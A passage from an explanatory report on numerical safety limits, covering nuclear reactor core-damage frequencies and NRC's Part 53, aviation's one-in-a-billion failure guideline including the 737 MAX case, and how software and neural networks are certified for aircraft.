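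Dutch rules come closer to what Russell described. They limit the probability of an accident that directly kills at least 10 people to 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit tightens with the square of the death toll, so for at least 100 deaths it is a hundred times stricter, at 1 in 10 million a year.

Russell's number therefore has a basis in European regulation, but there it applies to accidents with many deaths. No common European rule requires a reactor's risk of failure, or even of meltdown, to be below one in 10 million.

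### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The largest change to licensing since then is Part 53, a new set of rules that Congress asked for in 2019. The NRC published it on 30 March 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Companies may use Part 53 or the older rules.

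The older rules were written for water-cooled reactors, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 is meant to suit any technology. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that NRC officials expect it to allow approvals in 18 months or less and to cut the cost of an application by half or more.

Part 53 gives probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) a larger role. Under the older rules, a PRA mostly supplements other evidence. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* describes it as central to how Part 53 applicants classify safety equipment and plan for emergencies. But applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and the levels they intend to meet, which may be the 1986 health objectives or something else.

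The rule does set a fixed limit on radiation dose. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants must analyse a set of accidents that the plant's design has to withstand, and show that a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 25 rem over two hours. This requirement limits the dose in specified accidents and does not cap how often meltdowns happen. The NRC calls the 25 rem figure a design tool and denies that it is an acceptable dose for the public.

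When the agency consulted on the draft rule, several people asked it to be more specific. One wanted an "actual number set" of acceptable risk, and another thought the rule should include the health objectives. NRC (2026) rejected both suggestions in its reply to the comments. It pointed out that core damage may be impossible to define for some reactors, such as those whose fuel is already a molten salt. It also wrote that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

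Another commenter objected to the term "risk performance". He argued that people can measure performance, while a reactor's risk figure is calculated. The NRC kept the term, but his distinction is good.

The drawback of this flexibility is that applicants may not know in advance which measures the NRC will accept. In August 2026 the agency published a draft guide to acceptable measures, with comments due by 21 September (*Draft Regulatory Guide*, 2026). US reactor regulation has moved towards greater use of risk calculations, but it still lacks the fixed limit that the institute says it has.

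### How analysts calculate core-damage frequency

A PRA starts with events that could disturb a plant, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power. For each event, analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that branches on whether each safety system works or fails. They estimate the probability at each branch, often with a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to its components. Each path through the event tree is an accident sequence. The core-damage frequency is the total frequency of all sequences that end in severe damage to the fuel.

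For example, a plant that loses all its electrical power may be unable to cool its fuel, which keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. Suppose that:

- the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years;
- each of two diesel generators fails 2% of the time when needed;
- if both fail, there is a 10% chance that nobody restores power before the fuel is damaged.

These numbers are illustrative. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of this sequence is

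0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0000012 a year,

or about 1.2 in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of diesel failures have a cause that disables both generators, such as contaminated fuel or the same mistake in maintenance. This is a common-cause failure. The probability that both generators fail together in this way is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. The remaining 95% of failures are independent, so they disable both generators with a probability of (0.95 × 0.02)², or about 0.00036. The total is 0.00136, and the sequence now has a frequency of

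0.03 × 0.00136 × 0.10 = 0.0000041 a year,

or about 4 in a million. An assumption about one failure in twenty has more than tripled the result.

Dependence between failures also changes which improvements are worth making. With independent failures, a third diesel generator would cut the frequency fiftyfold, to 0.024 in a million. If the same 5% of failures disable all three generators, the frequency falls only from about 4 to 3 in a million. The operator might do better to buy a different kind of generator, with its own fuel supply, and keep it in another building.

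A single external event can have an even larger effect. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood knocks out both the grid connection and the diesel generators, and does so much damage that there is a 50% chance power isn't restored in time. This adds 50 in a million to the annual risk, more than ten times the risk from the rest of the sequence. The flood rate is also the hardest number to check, because reliable records rarely go back more than a few centuries. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators.

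A full assessment covers thousands of accident sequences. In the example with two generators, the loss of power accounts for about 4% of the NRC's core-damage benchmark, which leaves room for the other sequences. If the limit for all meltdowns were one in a million, the plant would fail on this sequence alone, even with perfectly independent generators.

The NRC compares the mean of the analysts' estimates with its goals. In its 1986 policy statement, it also asked for a way to attach confidence levels to the results, but Callan reported eleven years later that staff had not done so in practice. A reader who sees only the final frequency can't tell whether it rests on hundreds of recorded generator failures or on a guess about floods.

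### What early risk assessments found

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), led by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two US plants and estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year. This was fifty times the rate that the institute believes regulators allow.

The study's summary compared the risk from reactors with that from familiar hazards and made reactors look extremely safe. Critics attacked both the comparison and the calculations, so the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group reported that PRA was a sound method and that regulators should use it more. But it also found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and it could not tell whether the estimated risks were too high or too low.

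In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary of the Reactor Safety Study and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had already identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. It was therefore useful for finding weaknesses, even though its overall risk figure was doubtful.

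NUREG-1150, a larger NRC study, covered five plants in 1990. For accidents that start inside the plant, it estimated a mean core-damage frequency of about 4 in a million a year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi and about 340 in a million at Zion in Illinois. Improvements at Zion later cut its estimate to about 60 in a million. Zion had originally missed the core-damage benchmark while meeting the health objectives, the kind of conflict Callan described.

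The estimates for earthquakes were much less certain. The study used two sets of expert opinion about how often strong earthquakes strike. For the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, one set gave a mean core-damage frequency of about 3 in a million a year and the other about 77 in a million. The plant would therefore have failed a limit of one in a million with either set. Under a limit of 10 in a million, it would have passed with the first set and failed with the second.

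### The accident record

Three accidents at commercial power plants have severely damaged the cores of five reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have operated for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. That is one accident in about 7,000 reactor-years, or one damaged reactor in about 4,000. The rate would be higher if it included smaller episodes of melted fuel, such as those at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

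If every reactor had a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number of accidents in this period would have been about two, so three is unsurprising. At one in a million, the expected number would have been 0.02, and the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 750,000. The record therefore rules out one in a million as an average for the reactors the world has run. Three accidents are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 2,300.

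Several researchers have used the record to argue that the risk is higher than regulators and the industry suggest. After Fukushima, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four major meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years, leaving out Three Mile Island. They rounded the result down to 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, which implies a major accident every 10 to 20 years among the world's 440 or so reactors. They counted each damaged reactor at Fukushima separately, so three of the four meltdowns came from a single tsunami. This is reasonable for estimating how many reactors melt down, but it overstates how often separate accidents happen.

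The usual reply is that these reactors are too different to average. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that could become unstable at low power and had no containment building like those at Western plants. Fukushima's sea wall was too low for the tsunami. Regulators and operators also made changes after each accident. After Fukushima, for example, US plants bought portable pumps and generators that workers can connect if the installed equipment fails. Siu and colleagues, the NRC staff who objected to simple accident counts, made the same point.

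Some statistical evidence supports this reply. In 2017, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette examined a much larger set of nuclear accidents and incidents and found that the rate of costly events fell significantly after Chernobyl. They also found that a few extreme accidents caused most of the damage, so fewer small accidents do not guarantee fewer disasters. The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in 2016 that the accident record still contradicts the industry's very low calculated accident frequencies, even after allowing for reasonable differences between regions and periods.

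The critics are right that old Soviet reactors are poor evidence about a new American one. But analysts should be careful about excluding accidents whose causes operators have since fixed. Operators usually fix the causes after an accident, so this approach would eventually leave few, if any, accidents to count. A new reactor may avoid all the known problems and still have one that nobody has thought of.

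The record cannot confirm a figure of one in a million for a new design either. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require about three million reactor-years without a core-damage accident. If all of the world's 440 or so reactors were of that design, accumulating those reactor-years would take nearly 7,000 years.

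## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion figure come from?

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s while certifying Concorde, starting from a rough estimate of how often airliners crashed. It limits the probability, per flight hour, of each type of catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems. There are many such types, and crashes have many other causes, so manufacturers don't have to show that the whole aircraft will crash less than once in a billion hours.

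The Future of Life Institute modelled its proposed limits on AI risk partly on aviation's, but its limits are of a different kind because they would cover the total risk of major harm from an AI system.

### Severity and probability

The US rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers the systems and equipment of large aircraft, including airliners. Manufacturers must identify an aircraft's failure conditions, which are the effects that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in or near it, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud. More severe effects must be less likely.

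The FAA revised the rule in August 2024 and published new guidance with it, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The guidance sets out these classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest likelihood allowed | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
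| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their job fully, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The rule states these limits in words. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that contains the rule, describes an extremely improbable failure condition as one that nobody expects to happen during the total operational life of all aircraft of that type. The probabilities in the last column appear only in the guidance, which is not mandatory, and a manufacturer may use another method if the FAA finds it satisfactory. The previous guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), was not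 mandatory either.

The numbers are also approximate, so a calculated probability of three in a billion for a catastrophic condition can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. But a calculation below one in a billion isn't enough for approval if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### The Concorde calculation

The FAA guidance includes a short history of the figure. The British regulators reasoned as follows:

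1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. Systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours.
3. Checking this total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities, which was impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share.

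The result is

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The first two inputs were rough estimates, and the third was an assumption that made the work manageable. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the regulators' target allowed.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours. A failure condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring during the fleet's life, which roughly fits the FAA's definition of extremely improbable. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophic accidents is six. The real total should be lower if many conditions are well below the limit, but the manufacturer doesn't have to add them up to show this.

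The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since. It states that they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

### What the figure leaves out

The figure applies to failures of aircraft systems, and several common causes of accidents are outside it:

- **Crew and maintenance errors.** Manufacturers have to consider these, but the FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate their probabilities.
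- **Weather.** An analyst may include the probability of certain conditions, such as icing, when calculating how often a system failure would be dangerous. The figure does not cover a crash in a storm while every system is working.
- **Structure and some engine failures.** Separate rules cover the strength of the wings and fuselage, and engine parts that burst through their casing.
- **Sabotage.** The FAA excludes deliberate acts from the external events that analysts consider.

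The FAA also exempts some evacuation equipment, because so many things can lead to an evacuation that it could not define suitable scenarios for a calculation. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### How manufacturers argue that they comply

Nobody could test an aircraft for the three billion failure-free flight hours that the rule of three requires. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, so if the average flight took two hours, the world's airline fleet would need nearly 40 years to fly that many hours.

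Manufacturers start with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft, such as steering or cabin pressure, stopped working or worked wrongly. They then assign each failure condition to one of the classes in the table. This step relies on judgement, and the class determines how much analysis comes next. For a major condition, a comparison with a similar system that has a good service record may be enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions usually need a detailed analysis with calculated probabilities, although the FAA can accept engineering judgement alone for very simple, conventional systems.

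To calculate a probability, engineers often draw a fault tree, as analysts do for reactors. They may also work in the other direction, from each component to the effects of its failure. Software doesn't have a failure rate the way a pump does, so the FAA relies on development assurance for it rather than a calculated probability.

The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers have to assume that any one component may fail on any flight and show that the aircraft would survive. They meet this requirement mainly through redundancy, which means having more than one independent way to perform a function.

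There is a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen. The FAA does not allow probabilistic methods in deciding whether a failure qualifies, so the strictest requirement in the rule depends on engineering judgement.

### Why independence matters

Suppose that an aircraft has two channels that can move its control surfaces, and that losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both in the same hour is

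1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000,

or one in 10 billion, which is ten times better than the guideline.

Now suppose a shared fault, such as a defect in a power supply that feeds both channels, disables them together once in 10 million hours. That rate alone is 100 times the guideline's limit. The shared fault would also break the ban on single failures, because the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

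Engineers therefore look for shared causes separately from the fault tree. They check each area of the aircraft for systems that a leak or fire could damage together. They study outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a component.

A hidden failure can also undermine redundancy. If the second channel can fail without anyone noticing for 100 hours, the probability that it has already failed rises to 1 in 1,000 by the end of that period. The probability of losing both channels in the next hour is then

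1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/100,000,000,

which is ten times worse than the guideline. The FAA acknowledged in 2024 that its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying aircraft with hidden failures that could combine with another failure to cause an accident. The new rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such failures where practical. If a catastrophe needs only two failures and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability that the hidden failure is present must be at most 1 in 1,000.

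These calculations can be badly wrong even when engineers use them conscientiously. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries overheated within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events by then would have been less than 1 in 20,000. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later asked the FAA to make sure manufacturers justify the assumptions and data behind their assessments of new technology. The 2024 guidance responds to this recommendation.

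### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some conditions, their size and position made it too easy for a pilot to keep raising the nose towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. So Boeing added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

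In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It activated when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the acceleration were high, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the acceleration condition and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. Boeing let MCAS act on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

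The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem within seconds, counter it with the controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moves the tail. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail without simulating the sensor failure that might cause the movement. The NTSB pointed out that the tests therefore left out the other effects of a bad sensor, such as a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic.

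Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the more powerful version. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements told the inspector general they were unaware of it.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots lost control. All 189 people on board died. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before, but they switched off the trim motor and landed safely.

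Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to such a failure. Its staff then estimated that without a change to MCAS, a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly. The FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate only when a congressional committee released it in December 2019.

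If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one per 29 million flight hours. That rate is roughly 35 times the guideline for a catastrophic failure condition. The estimate was probably still too optimistic, since it implied only about a 1% chance of another such crash among the few hundred aircraft then in service over the next four and a half months.

The second crash came on 10 March 2019. A sensor failed shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the motor as the FAA had advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to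 compare both sensors, to activate only once each time the angle of attack is high, and never to overpower the pilots.

### What failed in the assessment

Boeing's central mistake was to class a false activation of MCAS as a major failure condition, which may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on three flights in the roughly one million hours the fleet had flown before regulators grounded it, and the limit would have allowed about ten. The failure may therefore have been rarer than its class required. A more accurate sensor failure rate would not have revealed the problem, because Boeing had misjudged what the failure would do.

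Boeing applied the method badly, as defenders of the method can point out. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the single-failure ban would have ruled out relying on one sensor. But the method's calculations did not reveal that the classification was wrong. To see that, somebody had to imagine the whole situation in the cockpit, including all the alarms that a bad sensor would set off.

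Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on pilots responding correctly to a false activation. The FAA does not ask for probabilities of crew error, so an assessment can treat the correct response as certain if the problem is recognisable and the workload is reasonable. Three crews faced a false activation in service, and two of them lost the aircraft. An assessment that holds only for the best pilots is a poor one, because airlines employ pilots with a wide range of experience. Some people blamed the crews' training, and Indonesian investigators listed crew performance and maintenance among nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash.

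In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can respond in time, and to consider what happens if they don't. The guidance also implements an instruction Congress passed after the crashes to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times.

The older text of the regulation, reprinted in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309*, required catastrophic failure conditions to be extremely improbable but did not mention single failures, which the FAA dealt with in its guidance. The 2024 rule put the single-failure ban into the regulation. This makes the ban firmer, but a manufacturer could still avoid it by underestimating how severe a failure would be.

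### The accident record

IATA (2026), the main trade association for airlines, counted 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Eight of them were fatal, and 394 people on board died. The rate was lower than in 2024 but slightly higher than the five-year average of 1.27.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, covers scheduled flights, while IATA also includes charter flights but leaves out some less serious accidents that ICAO counts. According to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*, ICAO recorded 85 accidents in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reported that fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, including 260 in one crash.

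Because fatal accidents are so rare, averages over several years are more informative. IATA calculates one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. If an average flight takes two hours, the recent rate is about one per 11 million flight hours. That is roughly a tenth of the British estimate for severe accidents in the 1960s, and about 90 times the one-in-a-billion figure.

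It is hard to say exactly how much of this improvement came from investigating accidents and fixing their causes. The numerical target has not changed, so a stricter target can't explain the improvement. Airlines replaced older aircraft with ones designed to meet the target, and engines and pilot training improved. But many fixes were responses to particular crashes. After an airliner hit a hillside near Washington in 1974, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

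The 2024 rule shows how slow this process can be. Part of it responds to recommendations the NTSB made in 1999, after two crashes in which a 737's rudder had probably jammed and moved the wrong way. Another part responds to a 2002 recommendation about worn components, made after an Alaska Airlines jet crashed because a screw mechanism in its tail had worn out. The FAA ordered repairs to existing aircraft much sooner, but took more than 20 years to add these lessons to its general design rules.

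Many accidents never produce a full set of lessons. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports that international rules required on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The completion rate was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate in 2025. Poor investigation may contribute to Africa's accident rate, though weak oversight and poor infrastructure could cause both problems.

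## How does aviation certify software, including learned software?

Aviation regulators rely on development assurance for software and do not ask for its failure rate. They are now adapting this approach to neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. So far they plan to allow these networks only in less critical functions, and only if the network stops learning before it enters service.

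### Why software gets no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from wear by running many copies. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes, each of which causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise.

In 2015, for example, the FAA told airlines to switch off the power on their 787s regularly. Boeing had found in the laboratory that each of the plane's four generator control units shut itself down after 248 days of continuous power, because a counter in its software overflowed. If a crew had switched on all four units at the same time, all four would have shut down together, possibly in flight, so the extra units would have given no protection. An average failure rate would describe this fault badly, since the failure was impossible for 248 days and then nearly certain.

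Most software faults depend on less predictable conditions, such as an unusual mix of sensor readings. A faulty program therefore has a failure rate, an average number of failures per million flight hours. When the acceptable rate is extremely low, it is difficult to establish the program's actual rate before the aircraft enters service.

### The levels of DO-178C

Most developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a way of complying with its rules. Engineers first work out the worst failure condition the software could contribute to. Its severity sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers have to meet.

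| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | The requirements, with no measure of code coverage |
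| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Many of the objectives concern requirements. Developers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements and write code to meet them. Reviewers check each step. Developers must also show traceability by linking each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to code and tests. This exposes missing functions and code that no requirement calls for. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some reviews and tests.

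Test coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the software. Spoilers, for example, are wing panels that help slow an aircraft after landing. Suppose the software deploys them if the pilot has armed them and either both main landing-gear legs are carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. At level C, one simulated landing could exercise that statement. At level A, testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests.

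The software could pass all four tests and still be dangerous. The Airbus A320 had spoiler logic much like this in 1993, when a Lufthansa crew landed one on a wet runway in Warsaw. One leg touched down well before the other and the wheels didn't spin up properly, so the spoilers stayed shut for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had done what its requirements specified, as MCAS later did on Boeing's 737 MAX, but the people who wrote the A320's requirements had not allowed for such a landing.

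DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that analysts cannot use it in a safety assessment the way they use a hardware component's failure rate. It also gives no guidance on methods that predict software reliability from development data, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. The standard therefore does not support assigning "level A software" a failure probability of one in a billion in a fault tree.

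### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

The rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine roughly 340,000 years and a thousand machines about 340 years.

Two papers published in 1993 argued that no known method gets around this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the usual guideline. If a program only just met this requirement, a single machine running it would take more than a million years on average to fail, and 10,000 machines running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce their first failure.

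Butler and Finelli also examined methods that predict a program's reliability from how quickly testers find and fix its errors. Using these methods to predict one failure in a billion hours would mean extrapolating to a rate far below any that anyone had observed. Fixing an error can also introduce a new one.

The other paper was *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London. They asked what a person should believe after a long test without a failure. In a standard Bayesian model, someone who starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give the program a probability of

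t / (t + s)

of surviving another s hours. If s equals t, this is one half. A program that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 10,000.

A person who already thinks well of the program can be more optimistic, but that optimism comes mostly from the prior belief. In the same model, the time that the program has an even chance of surviving rises by exactly one hour for each failure-free hour of testing. Someone who puts that time at a billion hours after a failure-free 10,000-hour test must have put it at 999,990,000 hours before the test.

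A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can show this in advance by running it. Neither paper claims that airborne software is unreliable.

### Writing the program more than once

Engineers protect against hardware failure with redundancy. A similar approach for software is to have separate teams write versions of the same program. If two versions each fail once in 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Running each version for about 96,000 hours without a failure, or 11 years on one machine, would support the 32,000-hour figure.

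John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two US universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a small program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million simulated inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 125 expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

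Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described a likely reason the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, so separate programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a given input. The average chance that one version fails is E[θ], where E means the average over all inputs. The chance that two versions both fail is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

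where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies. Two versions are only as good as independence predicts if every input is equally hard. For example, if versions fail on 10% of the hardest 1% of inputs and never on the rest, a single version fails 1 time in 1,000. Two versions fail together 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the 1 in a million that independence predicts.

Defenders of the method objected that Knight and Leveson had used students and a small problem. Professional teams with different tools might well do better, but someone would have to show by how much. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how rarely the versions fail together requires testing the combination, which would again take billions of hours.

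In the example above, a second version still cuts failures tenfold. Airbus has used different computers and separately written software in its flight controls since the A320. DO-178C allows this as extra protection but warns that people usually cannot measure how much it gives.

### Combining service hours with other evidence

Later researchers found a more useful way to combine development evidence with failure-free hours. They estimate how likely it is that a program contains no dangerous fault, rather than how rarely it fails, because a fault-free program will not fail however long people use it.

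Let p be the probability that the program is fault-free, and let λ be its failure rate if it is not. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

(p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(t + s))) / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λt))

Nobody knows λ, so in a conservative Bayesian method the analyst uses whichever value gives the worst result. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo published such an analysis in 2013. If an assessor is initially 90% sure that the program is fault-free, and the fleet has then flown for some number of hours without a failure, the chance of flying the same number again without one is at least 97%. If the assessor is initially 99% sure, the chance is at least 99.7%. Both are much better than the even chance in Littlewood and Strigini's earlier example.

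The method can also support a claim about a whole fleet before its first flight. An assessor who is 94% sure that the software has no catastrophic fault can be at least 94% sure that no such fault will cause a failure during the fleet's life. The one-in-a-billion limit gives about the same confidence for a single failure condition in a fleet that flies 60 million hours, and the assessor can reach this confidence without three billion hours of testing. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* uses this kind of reasoning to suggest building confidence in a new aircraft type in stages.

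However, the assessor needs a basis for the 94%. DO-178C does not supply one, and software with a fault can still have a good service record for a long time. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 suddenly pitched nose-down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people, after its flight-control software mishandled a series of false sensor readings. Australian investigators found no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. Anyone who had judged the software fault-free would have been wrong but would have seen no evidence of the fault for years.

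### Why neural networks do not fit the software rules

A neural network contains thousands or more adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples closely enough. For instance, a developer might train a network to find runways in camera images because nobody can write exact rules for what a runway looks like.

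A learned network breaks the chain of evidence that DO-178C requires. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that a designer cannot derive detailed requirements for such a network or trace its weights to what the aircraft needs. Analysts also struggle to list the ways a network can fail, because they may not be able to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

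Test coverage also stops being informative for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would benefit from workable rules, but anyone can check this technical point.

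The FAA still expects its general regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for neural networks that no longer change. Those regulations require that a system do its job and that its failures have acceptable effects, however it was built. The more detailed guidance on software and electronics does not fully cover these networks.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill this gap with what it calls learning assurance. Developers must control the training process, much as they must control the writing of code under DO-178C. They have to show that their data represents the conditions in which the network will operate, test the network on data it has not seen, and check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. EASA also asks for quantified limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data.

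The FAA is less convinced that controlling the process is enough. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its officials want evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, and how much those outputs change when the input changes slightly. This makes its approach to neural networks more statistical than its approach to ordinary software.

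### What regulators admit so far

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The FAA and EASA could accept it the way they accept DO-178C.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, July 2024 | A strategy with no binding requirements | Networks that no longer learn, starting with low-criticality functions |
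| EASA concept paper, Issue 2, March 2024 | Guidance for individual projects | Systems that assist people or work under their oversight |
| EASA proposal on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07), November 2025 | Proposed, not yet adopted | The same kinds of system |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3, June 2026 | Consultation closed in August | Also reinforcement learning and operations without a person present |
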